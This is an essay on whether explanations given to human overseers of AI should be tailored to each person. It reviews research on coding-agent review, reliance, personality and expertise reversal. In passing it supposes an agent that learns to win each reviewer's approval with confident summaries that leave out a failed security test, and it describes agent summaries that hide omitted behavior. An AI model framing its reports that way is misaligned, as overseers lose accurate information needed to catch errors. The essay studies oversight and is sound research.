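# Should explanations given to human overseers of AI be personalized to the individual?

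## What overseers need from explanations and how tailoring would be tested

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check what an AI system produces or does, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. An overseer is a person with that job, such as a radiologist who signs off an AI reading of a scan or a programmer who reviews code that an AI wrote. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Overseers usually receive explanations along with the output. An explanation here is anything meant to make an output, or the system behind it, understandable. It may be a stated reason, a highlighted passage, a summary of the system's reasoning, or an interpretability output, which is a finding about what happens inside the model, put into a form people can read.

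Tailoring, or personalization, means changing an explanation's content, form or timing to fit one person. The argument for it is that people differ in what they know, how they like to take in information and how well they do the job. Some supporters would tailor explanations to personality and habits of thinking, others to existing knowledge, and others to each overseer's record at catching errors. The alternative is to look for the single best explanation and give it to everyone.

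### A reviewer and a coding agent

Most of the recent evidence comes from software development. A coding agent is an AI system that plans a programming task, edits files and runs commands with little human involvement. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use such agents at work, 12 of them at one large technology company. A job typically starts with a plan that the developer and the agent revise together. The agent then works through the files and leaves a written trace of its reasoning. At the end, the developer has a diff (a line-by-line view of what changed), test results and the agent's summary of what it did and why. Some developers ask for more, including one who had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change to check that the parts connected properly.

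The developer must now decide whether this code goes into the product. Few developers read everything, and most never looked at the reasoning trace while the agent was running. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that they used four shortcuts to review the result. They treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent where their own knowledge ran out. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

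Most of these shortcuts rely on information about the code instead of the code itself, which works as long as the information matches the code. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a mismatch in which a patch omits behavior the user asked for, but the trace reads plausibly and the summary is clean and confident. We cannot tell from interviews how often developers miss such omissions, only that their habits make it possible.

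Oversight gets harder as the volume of AI-written code grows. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes one developer who reported that weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. The load on each reviewer doubled. The share of proposed changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The rate at which developers later undid merged changes stayed flat. The lost reviews may not have been catching much, or undone changes may be too coarse a measure to show what was missed. He, Agarwal and colleagues lean toward caution, since nobody sends back a change that nobody has examined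 closely.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured how often people miss errors in a narrower task, reviewing a coding agent's requests for permission to run commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for its own automatic check, and the testers had no code of their own at risk, so the overall rate may be too low for a professional guarding a live database. The decline within a session is harder to explain this way. Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans an agent presents. Plans may simply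 offer more to disagree with, but possibly what reviewers see, and when, also changes how carefully they check.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that workload is only part of the problem. The person overseeing an agent is usually also using it to get something done. The agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, repeated approvals dull attention, and people lose the skill needed to spot mistakes when the agent does all the work. They accept that better explanations would help but doubt that this would be enough, because reading an explanation takes the same attention that a long session wears down.

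*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier account by Sterz and colleagues, in which effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. Explanations help mainly with the knowledge. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants who tried to check every answer found it frustrating and ineffective. They wanted to know where the AI was strong or weak and how it reached its marks. An overseer with 15 seconds per answer can't use an explanation that takes a minute to absorb, even if it suits them well, unless it tells them which answers to skip.

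### Trust, reliance and four different outcomes

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behavior. Many studies blur the two. Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Overtrust is having more confidence in an AI than its reliability warrants. Overtrust and overreliance often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A developer who doesn't know a library may have only modest confidence in an AI agent's use of it, yet approve the agent's faulty code because they can't check it. A developer who overtrusts the agent may still catch the bug if their employer requires a full manual review.

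A high rate of correct decisions does not show appropriate reliance either. If an agent gets 95 out of 100 changes right, a reviewer who approves everything decides correctly 95% of the time but catches none of the five errors. Rejecting everything would catch all five, but it would also block the 95 good changes. Tests therefore need to count both the errors caught and the good work wrongly rejected. The choice of participants also matters. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, who are not the people most organizations would want as overseers.

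Studies of explanations measure four outcomes: whether people like the explanation, whether they feel they understand the AI, whether they actually understand it, and whether they catch its errors. These studies often treat one outcome as a stand-in for another, but only catching errors is oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, and a reviewer's liking an explanation does not by itself lower either.

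Whether people like an explanation and feel they understand it is easiest to measure, because a questionnaire is enough. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding AI-written explanations to charts about a model's behavior raised perceived understanding and perceived trust among 128 participants. This result doesn't show whether they understood any better. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that simplified explanations can lead people to overestimate what they know about a model.

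Measuring whether people actually understand an explanation requires a test with right answers. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, built one from the step-by-step text that reasoning models write before answering. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time, had the model rewrite a later sentence, and recorded which deletions changed it. Then 80 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, read the same text and picked which of four earlier sentences the later one had depended on. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither education nor experience with AI helped. The texts dealt with school arithmetic, so readers could follow the content and probably felt that they understood it. The test does not measure how many errors a person would catch, because a reader can spot a wrong sum without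 knowing which sentence led the model to it.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how well people predicted, how well they understood the model, and how well they located its weak regions. The 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals with help from a deliberately flawed model and plots showing how each factor, such as wind or temperature, affected its predictions. Their average error was 99 rentals, compared with the model's 121. They correctly answered about 48% of the questions on how the model worked, where chance was 20%, and located its weak regions about 33% of the time, where chance was 17%. The study is small and preliminary, but its participants improved on the model's predictions while failing to identify most of the places where it went wrong, a difference that measuring only one of the three outcomes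 would have missed.

The choice of outcome matters when testing tailoring because it can change which explanation performs best. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a comparison of three kinds of saliency map (heat maps marking the parts of an image that influenced a model). Which kind came out best depended on whether the maps were judged by people's ratings, their scores on objective tasks or the usual computational measures. Outcomes can also conflict. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's answer and trusted it more were less likely to notice flaws in its reasoning. A system that gives each overseer the explanation they rate highest could therefore improve ratings while making them worse at oversight.

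### What an explanation can be fitted to

The first option is to tailor explanations to cognitive style or personality traits. A cognitive style is a supposedly stable preference for how to take in or process information, such as visually rather than verbally. A trait is a lasting characteristic measured by questionnaire, such as openness or conscientiousness. A large part of the appeal is that an organization could sort its whole workforce with a single questionnaire.

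Tailoring to prior knowledge means fitting the explanation to what the overseer already knows about the task or the system. The developer who was new to Go could use a note on how that language handles errors, but a Go veteran would lose time reading it.

Measuring an overseer's performance requires watching them work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. They mean this mainly as a way to detect failing attention, but the results could also be used to choose which kind of support the reviewer gets next.

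The last option is to ask overseers what they prefer. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. Their most common worry, named by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. The survey doesn't show that milestone check-ins catch such bugs. Preferences are easy to collect, but using them means once again basing a decision about catching errors on what people like, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike designs that reduce overreliance.

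These four bases for tailoring can call for different explanations for the same person. The Go beginner might score as a visual learner on a questionnaire, need background on the language, miss mainly error-handling bugs in a test with planted bugs, and ask for a two-line summary. Evidence that tailoring on one basis works is not evidence that tailoring on the other three does.

A second distinction is between tailoring the form of an explanation and tailoring its argument. Suppose an agent's change speeds up a program but breaks one security check, and a test fails as a result. Tailoring the form means giving one reviewer a paragraph and another a diagram, both of which include the failed test. Tailoring the argument means choosing the reasons each reviewer will find convincing, so a reviewer who cares about speed hears about the speed. The explanation may then omit the failed test without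 saying anything false. The two kinds of tailoring are harder to tell apart when an explanation is shortened, because something has to be left out. One workable check is whether two reviewers who compared their explanations would find the same facts about the change in both.

The distinction matters more when the system learns from approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training on the approvals of tired reviewers could push agents toward confident summaries that are easy to skim. If the system also had a profile of each reviewer, training could push it toward whatever wins that person's approval. Experiments are needed to test whether tailored arguments do win agreement for wrong answers.

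### When differences between people are worth acting on

People differ in how they use explanations. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) asked participants how they check an AI's reasoning trace. Some began by judging whether the opening plan was sensible, others went to the key assumptions, and others looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. These differences alone do not show that each person should get a different display.

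A test could give two equally large groups of overseers, A and B, the same explanation in two formats. It would measure the share of an AI's errors that each group catches with each format, at equal false alarm rates.

| | Text | Charts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 70% | 60% |
| Group B | 58% | 64% |
| Everyone | 64% | 62% |

Group A does better with text and group B does better with charts. This is a crossover interaction, meaning that different formats are best for different groups. (The old claim that people learn better when teaching matches their learning style depends on finding such an interaction.) If everyone must have the same format, text is the better choice, with an average of 64%. If each group gets its own best format, the average is halfway between 70% and 64%, which is 67%. The value of tailoring is the difference between this average and the best average for any single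 format, which here is three percentage points.

The three-point gain assumes that everyone is put in the right group. A member of A who wrongly gets charts loses 10 points, and a member of B who wrongly gets text loses 6. If the same share e of each group is misclassified, the average loss is 8e points, and tailoring yields 67 − 8e. At e = 0.375 that equals 64, the same as text for everyone, and at higher error rates tailoring does worse. A questionnaire that sorts two people in three correctly would leave a gain of a third of a point. One that did no better than a coin toss would give 63%, a point below text for everyone. Because mistakes about group A lose more points, a careful designer would give charts only to people who very probably belong to B.

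Now suppose that group B catches 50% of errors with text and 40% with charts, while A's figures stay the same. Group membership strongly predicts performance, since A beats B by 20 points in either format, but text is best for both groups. Perfect tailoring would therefore show everyone text, so it would gain nothing over the 60% achieved by giving everyone text without tailoring. The grouping might help an employer decide whom to hire or train, but not which explanation to show. Tailoring can also gain nothing when the groups benefit from text by different amounts. If B scored 58% with text and 57% with charts, text would help A far more than B, which is an interaction, but it would still be the better format for both.

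Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, work this out in general for marketing messages. In their simplest model there are two options, and each person has an outcome under each. Outcomes spread around their average with standard deviation σ, the averages differ by d, and ρ is the correlation between one person's two outcomes. With s = σ√(2(1 − ρ)), the gain from giving everyone their better option is

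gain = s·φ(d/s) − d·[1 − Φ(d/s)]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The gain rises with the spread σ, and it falls as the gap d or the correlation ρ grows.

People tend to forget the correlation between a person's results with different formats (ρ), which may be the most important term for oversight. If catch rates vary between people by 10 points (σ), text beats charts by 2 points on average (d), and a person's result with text doesn't predict their result with charts (ρ = 0), perfect tailoring gains 4.7 points. The gain falls to 3.1 points at ρ = 0.5 and 1.0 at ρ = 0.9. A careful, knowledgeable reviewer will probably do well with either format and a tired one badly with both, which would make ρ high. That is a guess, but expecting large gains from tailoring the format also requires guessing that ρ is low.

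Shchetkina and Berman tested the model on two large field experiments that sent people text messages encouraging flu vaccination, with 22 versions of the message in one and 19 in the other. Compared with sending everyone the best single message, personalizing gave a relative improvement of 4% in the first experiment and 18% in the second. Much of the difference arose because the second experiment had better information about recipients, including their vaccination history. They found that adding messages can shrink the gain, because a longer list is more likely to include one that is close to the best for everyone.

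Medicine uses the same comparison. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) measures the value of knowledge about individual patients by how much better the results are when each patient gets the best treatment for them than when all get the best single treatment. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary statistics alone?* (2022) splits that benefit in two. Group averages from an ordinary trial are enough to compute the part that comes from knowing a patient's group, but not the further part that comes from knowing everything relevant about the individual. Similarly, a study that sorts overseers into visual and verbal types can measure only the benefit of that sorting, and another way of sorting the same people might do better.

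In a fair test of tailored explanations, researchers would first sort the overseers into groups and then randomly assign both formats within each group. If everyone received their matching format, the study could not separate the effect of the match from the effect of the format. The researchers would plant errors in known places and count both the errors caught and the good work wrongly rejected. Showing a crossover requires two results, text ahead in one group and charts ahead in the other, and each rests on only half of the participants. Tailoring must also be compared with the best single format, which may not be the one already in use. In the first example, tailoring appears to gain five points when compared with charts for everyone, but it gains only three over text for everyone, the better single format.

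## The case for tailoring to personality and cognitive style

An explanation helps only the people who read it, and people differ in how willing they are to read one. Psychologists measure part of this difference as need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. A reviewer high in need for cognition may open every panel an AI system offers, while one low in it may close a panel after two seconds. Designers who look for the single best explanation will tend to settle on one that works for average or keen readers. Improving its content won't help people who never open it unless the delivery changes too.

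The main proponents of this position are the computer scientists Cristina Conati, at the University of British Columbia, and Katrien Verbert, at KU Leuven in Belgium. *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, which they wrote with colleagues, argues that research on explainable AI (XAI) must go beyond "one-size-fits-all explanations". They want systems that build a model of each user and use it to decide whether to explain, how much detail to give, whether to use text or graphics, and whether to wait for the user to ask. The model would combine lasting traits with passing states such as confusion. If a user seemed confused by an explanation, the system might stop offering explanations. If it also had evidence that the user reads poorly, it could instead offer a version with less text.

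Conati, Verbert and colleagues argue against relying on users to choose their own explanations, because users often don't want to customize software or don't know how. They also cite a study in which people's preference between visual and textual explanations did not match which was more effective. They would still give users final control. Their argument is good, but it also counts against any study that judges tailored explanations by how much people like them, as many in this field do.

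*From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of psychological theories in human-computer interaction, calls for explanations whose detail and format vary with users' knowledge, cognitive style and goals. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked laypeople to rate six kinds of explanation in written scenarios such as a refused loan, and found that the kind people valued depended on the person and the situation. However, participants imagined receiving a decision and did not have to check one. Most of the other evidence concerns traits such as need for cognition and abilities such as reading. Little of it covers cognitive style in the narrow sense of visual versus verbal thinking.

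### Which students read a tutor's explanations

The most detailed studies use a tutoring program that teaches university students a method for solving constraint satisfaction problems. In these problems, every variable needs a value compatible with the others, as in a timetable without clashes. After every action, the program predicts whether the student is learning well by comparing how they use its tools with patterns from 110 earlier students. If it predicts that the student is not, it gives a hint, such as advice to use the reset button less. An earlier trial found that students learned more with these hints than without them.

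In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021) added a button that opened an explanation of each hint, with six pages of text and graphics. Three pages covered why the student had received the hint, and three covered how the program had worked it out, including the weights of the rules behind the student's score.

The researchers recruited 72 students and measured 11 characteristics: need for cognition, the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), two forms of curiosity, reading proficiency, perceptual speed and visual working memory. The program gave no hints to 25 students because it classified them as not needing any. Of the other 47, 30 had the explanation button and 17 did not.

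Six of the 30 students never opened an explanation. The other 24 spent an average of 38.5 seconds per hint looking at the pages, but individual averages ranged from under a second to 140 seconds. Students with a higher need for cognition read for longer, and the trait accounted for about 28% of the variation in reading time. This is good evidence for the first step of the argument, that some people leave explanations largely unread.

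The evidence that reading the explanations helps is weaker. Students who opened them achieved 49% of the possible improvement between a test before the session and one after it, compared with 45% for students who had no explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students who opened explanations did trust the hints more, find them more helpful and express more interest in getting them again.

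Students low in conscientiousness tended to learn more when hints came with explanations, while students high in it tended to learn less. Conati, Barral and colleagues suggest that conscientious students act on a hint without being given a reason, whereas others need one. Good readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, but poor readers found them more confusing, probably because the pages held so much text.

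The conscientiousness result is a crossover interaction, the kind of result that would support tailoring, but it is fragile. Conati, Barral and colleagues tested the 11 characteristics one at a time, and only this one altered learning, with a p-value of 0.035. If none of the characteristics had a real effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. They corrected for testing several outcomes but not for testing several characteristics. They also excluded the six students who never opened an explanation from the learning analysis, so the explanation group included only students willing to open one, while the control group probably included some who would not have.

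### A redesign for students who skip explanations

The next trial targeted the reluctant readers. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, reasoned that students low in need for cognition skip explanations and that students low in conscientiousness benefit from them, so students low in both would gain the most from a push to read them. They recruited 39 students who scored below the earlier sample's median on both traits and assigned 23 to a redesigned version and 16 to the original. The analysis excluded three of the 23 because they received no hints.

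The redesign did not change the content of the explanations. The first page now opened automatically beside the hint, with a line of text pointing it out. Students who tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds saw a message about the value of reading it and had to confirm. The 27-second threshold came from the median time that students high in need for cognition had spent in the earlier study.

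Students with the redesign looked at explanations for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds in the control group (r = 0.70, a large effect). Fourteen of the 20 went past the first page, compared with three of the 16 controls. The automatic opening seems to explain most of the increase, since seven of the ten students who saw the confirmation message dismissed it, though some of them had already read the explanations at length for earlier hints.

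The gap in learning was far larger than anything in the first study. Students with the redesign achieved 70% of their possible improvement and the controls 20%, a standardized difference of d = 2.88. If scores in both groups followed normal curves, a randomly chosen student with the redesign would learn more than a randomly chosen control about 98 times in 100. An effect this large is hard to believe because the redesign added only about 27 seconds of reading per hint. Students in the first study received 2.6 hints on average, and at that rate the extra reading comes to little more than a minute. The added pages also explained how the tutor chose its hints, not the method on the test. Students who understood the hints better may have used the program better, but the groups were so small that the true effect is probably much smaller.

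If the effect is real, Bahel and colleagues found a better design for reluctant readers, which is useful, but they did not test whether tailoring helps. No students high in the two traits took part, so nobody knows how they would have done with the redesign. If they also learn more when the first page opens by itself, the best policy is to open it for everyone and skip the personality test. Tailoring is better only if the redesign is worse than the original for students high in these traits, and the main reason to expect that is the fragile conscientiousness result from the first study. Keen readers would have opened the page anyway, so opening it for them mostly saves a click.

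Research on music recommendations gives some reason to think that one design could serve everyone. In *To Explain or not to Explain*, Millecamp, Htun and colleagues (2019) had 71 people build one playlist with explanations of the recommended songs and another without. People low in need for cognition were more confident in their playlist when they had explanations, which users had to click a button to see. When the researchers ran a later study with the explanations always visible, the effect of need for cognition disappeared, although openness and musical expertise affected some of the users' ratings. This is only one null result, but if a trait matters mainly because some people won't click a button, it would be simpler to show everyone the explanations than to measure the trait.

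Tailoring also requires learning each person's traits. Conati, Verbert and colleagues doubt that systems can always rely on questionnaires, so they tried to infer traits from behavior. They report classifying people as high or low in need for cognition with 67% accuracy from eye movements, after observing most of the session. Accuracy was 68% for reading proficiency after 30 seconds of eye tracking, and 85% for conscientiousness after about two minutes of logged actions. In the earlier example of text and charts, 67% accuracy would eliminate nearly all of the three-point gain, while 85% would leave 1.8 points. An employer could use a questionnaire instead, but those scores also contain errors.

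### Matched explanations in a game and a school

A few researchers have matched explanations to personality. In *Exploring Personality-Driven Personalization in XAI*, Li, Yang and Wang (2024) asked 11 people to take a 20-question personality test and rank three explanation formats: a decision tree, a text and a factor graph (a diagram of which factors led to the recommendation). They trained a small neural network on the answers to predict a person's favorite format from their personality. Six new people then played a navigation game in which an AI adviser recommended one of three paths at each of three checkpoints. Three players saw explanations in their predicted favorite format, and the other three saw them in their predicted least favorite.

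Players given their favorite format followed the advice in seven of nine choices (78%), and those given their least favorite did so in four of nine (44%). A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in three, even if we treat each player's three choices as independent. The original survey also always paired a given format with the same loan application, with text for the high-risk applicant and the decision tree for the low-risk one, so people may have been reacting partly to the case. And comparing a favorite with a least favorite doesn't show how either would fare against one good format for everyone.

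The study's outcome measure is a bigger problem for anyone interested in oversight. Li and colleagues measured whether players followed the AI's recommendations. The recommendations were random, the players knew that the AI was right only a third of the time, and all three paths took the same time on average, so following the advice gained them nothing. The researchers counted the higher rate of agreement as a success because they took it as a sign of trust, but an employer who wanted people to check the AI's advice would have no reason to welcome it.

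*Personality-based tailored explainable recommendation for trustworthy smart learning system* (Takami, Flanagan and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger trial with a similar limitation. The trial involved 217 high-school students whose mathematics software recommended quizzes. The researchers sorted the students into three profiles, "Diligent", "Fearful" and "Agreeable", and wrote a different kind of persuasive message for each. Earlier research suggested that conscientious people respond to authority, fearful people to commitments and agreeable people to people they like, so the messages used facts such as how many top achievers or classmates had solved a quiz. Over 18 days, students who received the messages used the recommendations more than students in the control group.

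Control students, however, saw only the standard explanation, so the trial can't separate the effect of matching a message to a student's personality from the effect of adding any encouragement. A third group that received mismatched messages would have helped. Takami and colleagues also generated the messages separately from the process that chose the quizzes. They tailored the argument for accepting a recommendation, but included nothing in it to help students judge whether the recommendation was good. That may be acceptable when the worst outcome is that a student takes an unhelpful quiz.

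Millecamp, Conati and Verbert (2022), in *Knowing me, knowing you*, instead varied the form of explanations for songs, showing them automatically or on request, and as a sentence alone or with graphs. Users with little musical expertise preferred text alone, while users low in openness preferred having the graphs. These results, too, are only about preference.

### How often researchers test for traits

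A single study that covers many traits and outcomes can easily mislead, so a survey of the whole field is useful. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) covers 158 user studies from 124 papers published between 2017 and 2022. The papers tested explanations in recommender systems (software that suggests songs, films, restaurants and the like). Researchers often recorded who their participants were, but only 31 of the papers tested whether any user characteristic, including age, gender and experience, changed the effect of an explanation. Those 31 papers reported an effect in a little under half of their 165 findings.

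Most of the findings concern how people felt about the explanations or the system. The largest group, 39 findings, is about the explanation's perceived quality, and another 27 are about its persuasiveness. Only 15 are about effectiveness, the category closest to good decisions. Seven of those show an effect and eight show none. Even in this category, some researchers measured the quality of people's decisions, while others only asked participants how effective they thought the explanation or system was. No paper in the survey tested the Big Five traits on anything except perceived quality and persuasiveness.

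Wardatzky and colleagues report that need for cognition, the trait at the center of the tutoring research, generally made no difference. Six papers tested it, with 17 findings across all outcomes, though results were mixed for perceived quality and transparency. Decision-making style, which is closer to a cognitive style, looks more promising. Three papers compared groups such as rational and intuitive decision-makers and found effects on several outcomes, including trust and effectiveness. But almost all of these findings come from recommendations of places to visit, and two of the three papers share the same authors.

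It is also hard to tell which effects hold up, because most pairings of a characteristic with an outcome appear in only one or two studies, and none appears in more than five. Only one of the 124 papers repeated an earlier study. It found that extraversion affected how persuasive explanations were, which the original had not found, but the second study's participants came from a different country and included far more men. Many of the studies that found no effect had small samples and may have missed real ones. However, published results probably overstate how often effects occur, since researchers are more likely to report an effect than its absence.

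### From students and consumers to overseers

The tutoring program is a poor model for oversight because its hints were usually worth following. An explanation that gets students to take good advice seriously will help them learn, but an overseer's job matters most when the advice is bad. Neither tutoring study included deliberately wrong hints, so neither can show whether students who read more would have been better at rejecting them. In the first study, explanations raised trust in the hints without measurably raising learning. The same result would be worrying in a reviewer of AI-written code, because greater trust makes it easier to approve faulty code. Studies of traits in AI-assisted decisions, where researchers can score each decision as right or wrong, are closer to oversight.

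Findings about user satisfaction also don't transfer well to oversight. In the trial by Bahel and colleagues, students tended to find the redesigned explanations more distracting and confusing than the control group found the originals, though the differences were not statistically significant. Yet the students with the redesign learned more. If that pattern is real, a team that chose designs by user ratings would have rejected the one that helped students learn more. Satisfaction is a reasonable goal for a music service, where a listener can skip a bad song, but less so for radiology, where a missed tumor can harm a patient.

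Overseers also differ from the students in these studies, who were free to ignore the explanations, as many did. An employer can make reading explanations part of the job and can hire careful people. Both would narrow the differences in engagement that tailoring is supposed to address. They wouldn't remove them, since most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed were professionals and still never looked at an agent's reasoning trace while it ran. Unread explanations are surely useless to overseers too, but the evidence doesn't show that a personality test is the way to get them read.

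Time is another difficulty, because the redesign worked by getting students to spend about 34 seconds on each hint, more than twice as long as participants in the AI grading workshops had for each answer.

Students' attention also faded quickly. They typically looked at the first page for 5 to 40 seconds the first three times it opened automatically, but for only 0.8 to 5 seconds the fourth to sixth times. Much of the text was the same each time, so they missed little by skimming it. But an overseer may see hundreds of explanations a day, each about a new output that may contain a new error. Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command less often as they saw more prompts, and overseers of any personality could likewise pay less attention to explanations that open automatically.

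## The case for tailoring to what the overseer already knows

An overseer who lacks the right background can read every word of an explanation and still be unable to use it. Supporters of tailoring to knowledge would therefore give the developer who was new to Go more background than they would give a Go veteran. They claim that beginners need the extra help and that it makes experts do worse. Tailoring depends on the second, more surprising claim, because if the background never harmed experts, everyone could have it.

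### How explanations fill working memory

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, explains why extra help could do harm. Working memory contains what a person is currently thinking about. It can hold only a few new items at once, and people lose those within seconds unless they keep rehearsing them. Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation place on working memory.

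Some of the load, which psychologists call intrinsic, comes from the material itself. It depends less on how much there is to read than on how many pieces the reader must consider together. Suppose a coding agent rewrites the check that decides who can log in to a system. To judge the change, a reviewer has to keep in mind the old condition, the new one, the order in which the program evaluates them and what happens if one fails. A list of 20 renamed files is longer but easier to review, because the reviewer can check each name and then forget it.

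Poor presentation adds extraneous load. If the agent's summary is in one window and refers to line 212 of a file in another, the reviewer must remember the sentence while looking for the line. This is the split-attention effect, and the usual remedy is to put the comment beside the code. Redundant detail also adds load. If a diff plainly shows that the agent renamed a variable, the reviewer must still read a paragraph describing the new name to find out that it contains nothing new.

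The two kinds of load add up. A clumsy layout does little harm when the material is easy, because the reader has capacity to spare, but with hard material it can push the total past what the reader can handle, and they can no longer follow.

Prior knowledge changes this sum because people store what they know in organized units called schemas. An experienced programmer recognizes the login check as a standard pattern and can hold it in mind as one item, while a beginner has to keep track of each part. The same diff therefore has a lower intrinsic load for the expert. A note explaining the pattern helps the beginner by supplying the missing structure. For the expert, the note is redundant, but reading it and matching it to what they know still takes attention.

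### Help that turns into a hindrance

In the late 1990s, Sweller and his colleagues Slava Kalyuga and Paul Chandler tested this with trainee electricians who were learning from wiring diagrams. Inexperienced trainees did better when the diagrams had explanatory text built into them. As the trainees learned more, the text helped less, and the diagram alone became more effective. The researchers later named this the expertise reversal effect.

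*The expertise reversal effect* (2019), a summary of their work, links the pattern to the two presentation problems. Beginners need both the diagram and the text, and separating them splits their attention, so the best design for beginners combines them. Experts need only the diagram, so the best design for them leaves the text out. This makes it hard to design a single display for both groups, because text built into a diagram is the hardest kind to ignore.

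The effect has been found with literature as well as technical diagrams. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a 2010 experiment by Oksa and colleagues that used extracts from Shakespeare's plays. One version had a modern English translation and explanatory notes after each line, and the other had only the original text. Novices learned better with the added material, but Shakespeare experts learned better without it.

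The most recent meta-analysis is by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025). Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports that it combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. People with low prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support (d = 0.505), while people with high prior knowledge learned more with low support (d = −0.428). If scores are normally distributed, a random novice with high support would outscore one with low support about 64% of the time, and a random expert with low support would outscore one with high support about 62% of the time.

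On average, this is a true crossover, and the two differences are similar in size, though published studies may exaggerate both. The effect was smaller in languages and the humanities and strongest in higher education, which is probably the closest of these settings to professional work.

A crossover still doesn't settle how much an organization would gain by sorting its overseers. If a share p of them are novices, giving everyone high support costs the experts an average of 0.428(1 − p) standard deviations across the whole team. Giving everyone low support costs the novices 0.505p. Perfect sorting avoids the smaller of these two losses:

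gain = min[0.505p, 0.428(1 − p)]

In a team that is half novices, high support is the better single policy, and perfect sorting improves on it by 0.21 standard deviations. Sorting remains worthwhile until about 46% of each group get the wrong version, which is close to the 50% expected from random sorting. In a team with only one novice in ten, perfect sorting improves on low support for everyone by just 0.05 standard deviations, and the gain disappears once about 12% of each group get the wrong version. A radiology department full of senior staff would therefore have little reason to sort them by medical knowledge, while a software company that hires many beginners might have good reason to sort its staff.

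Knowledge is a continuum, although these figures divide people into two groups. This makes sorting less precise, but it probably also makes mistakes less harmful. A questionnaire will most often misplace people near the middle, where extra support is starting to hinder rather than help and neither version is much better than the other.

### What counts as an expert

"Expert" in these studies means someone who knows a lot about the specific task, which a senior job title does not guarantee. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), the "experts" were students learning statistical analysis who had been randomly assigned an introductory text with added examples and illustrations. Half of the study's 93 students then used a computer program with explanations, and the other half used the same program without them. The reversal appeared on a transfer test,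 in which students applied what they had learned to new problems, but not on a test of how much they remembered.

The groups were small, about 23 students each, but random assignment makes the study unusually informative. In most comparisons of novices and experts, the experts may also be older, more able or more interested in the subject, whereas here only the introductory text differed. The transfer result is the more relevant one for oversight, since overseers have to spot errors they haven't seen before.

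The experiment also shows that one good text can change which group a person belongs to. Tailoring to knowledge therefore can't rely on a questionnaire that employees fill in once, as tailoring to personality might. A reviewer who needs an explanation of Go's error handling in March may find it a nuisance by May. An employer could also teach the reviewer about error handling once, instead of attaching the same note to every diff.

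People who know more do not always learn more. In *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues analyzed 8,776 effect sizes and found that prior knowledge predicted learning gains only weakly, and that results varied enormously between studies. This fits with the reversal, because knowledge that helps learning with one kind of instruction can hinder it with another. A test of what overseers know is therefore useful only together with evidence about which explanation works at each level of knowledge.

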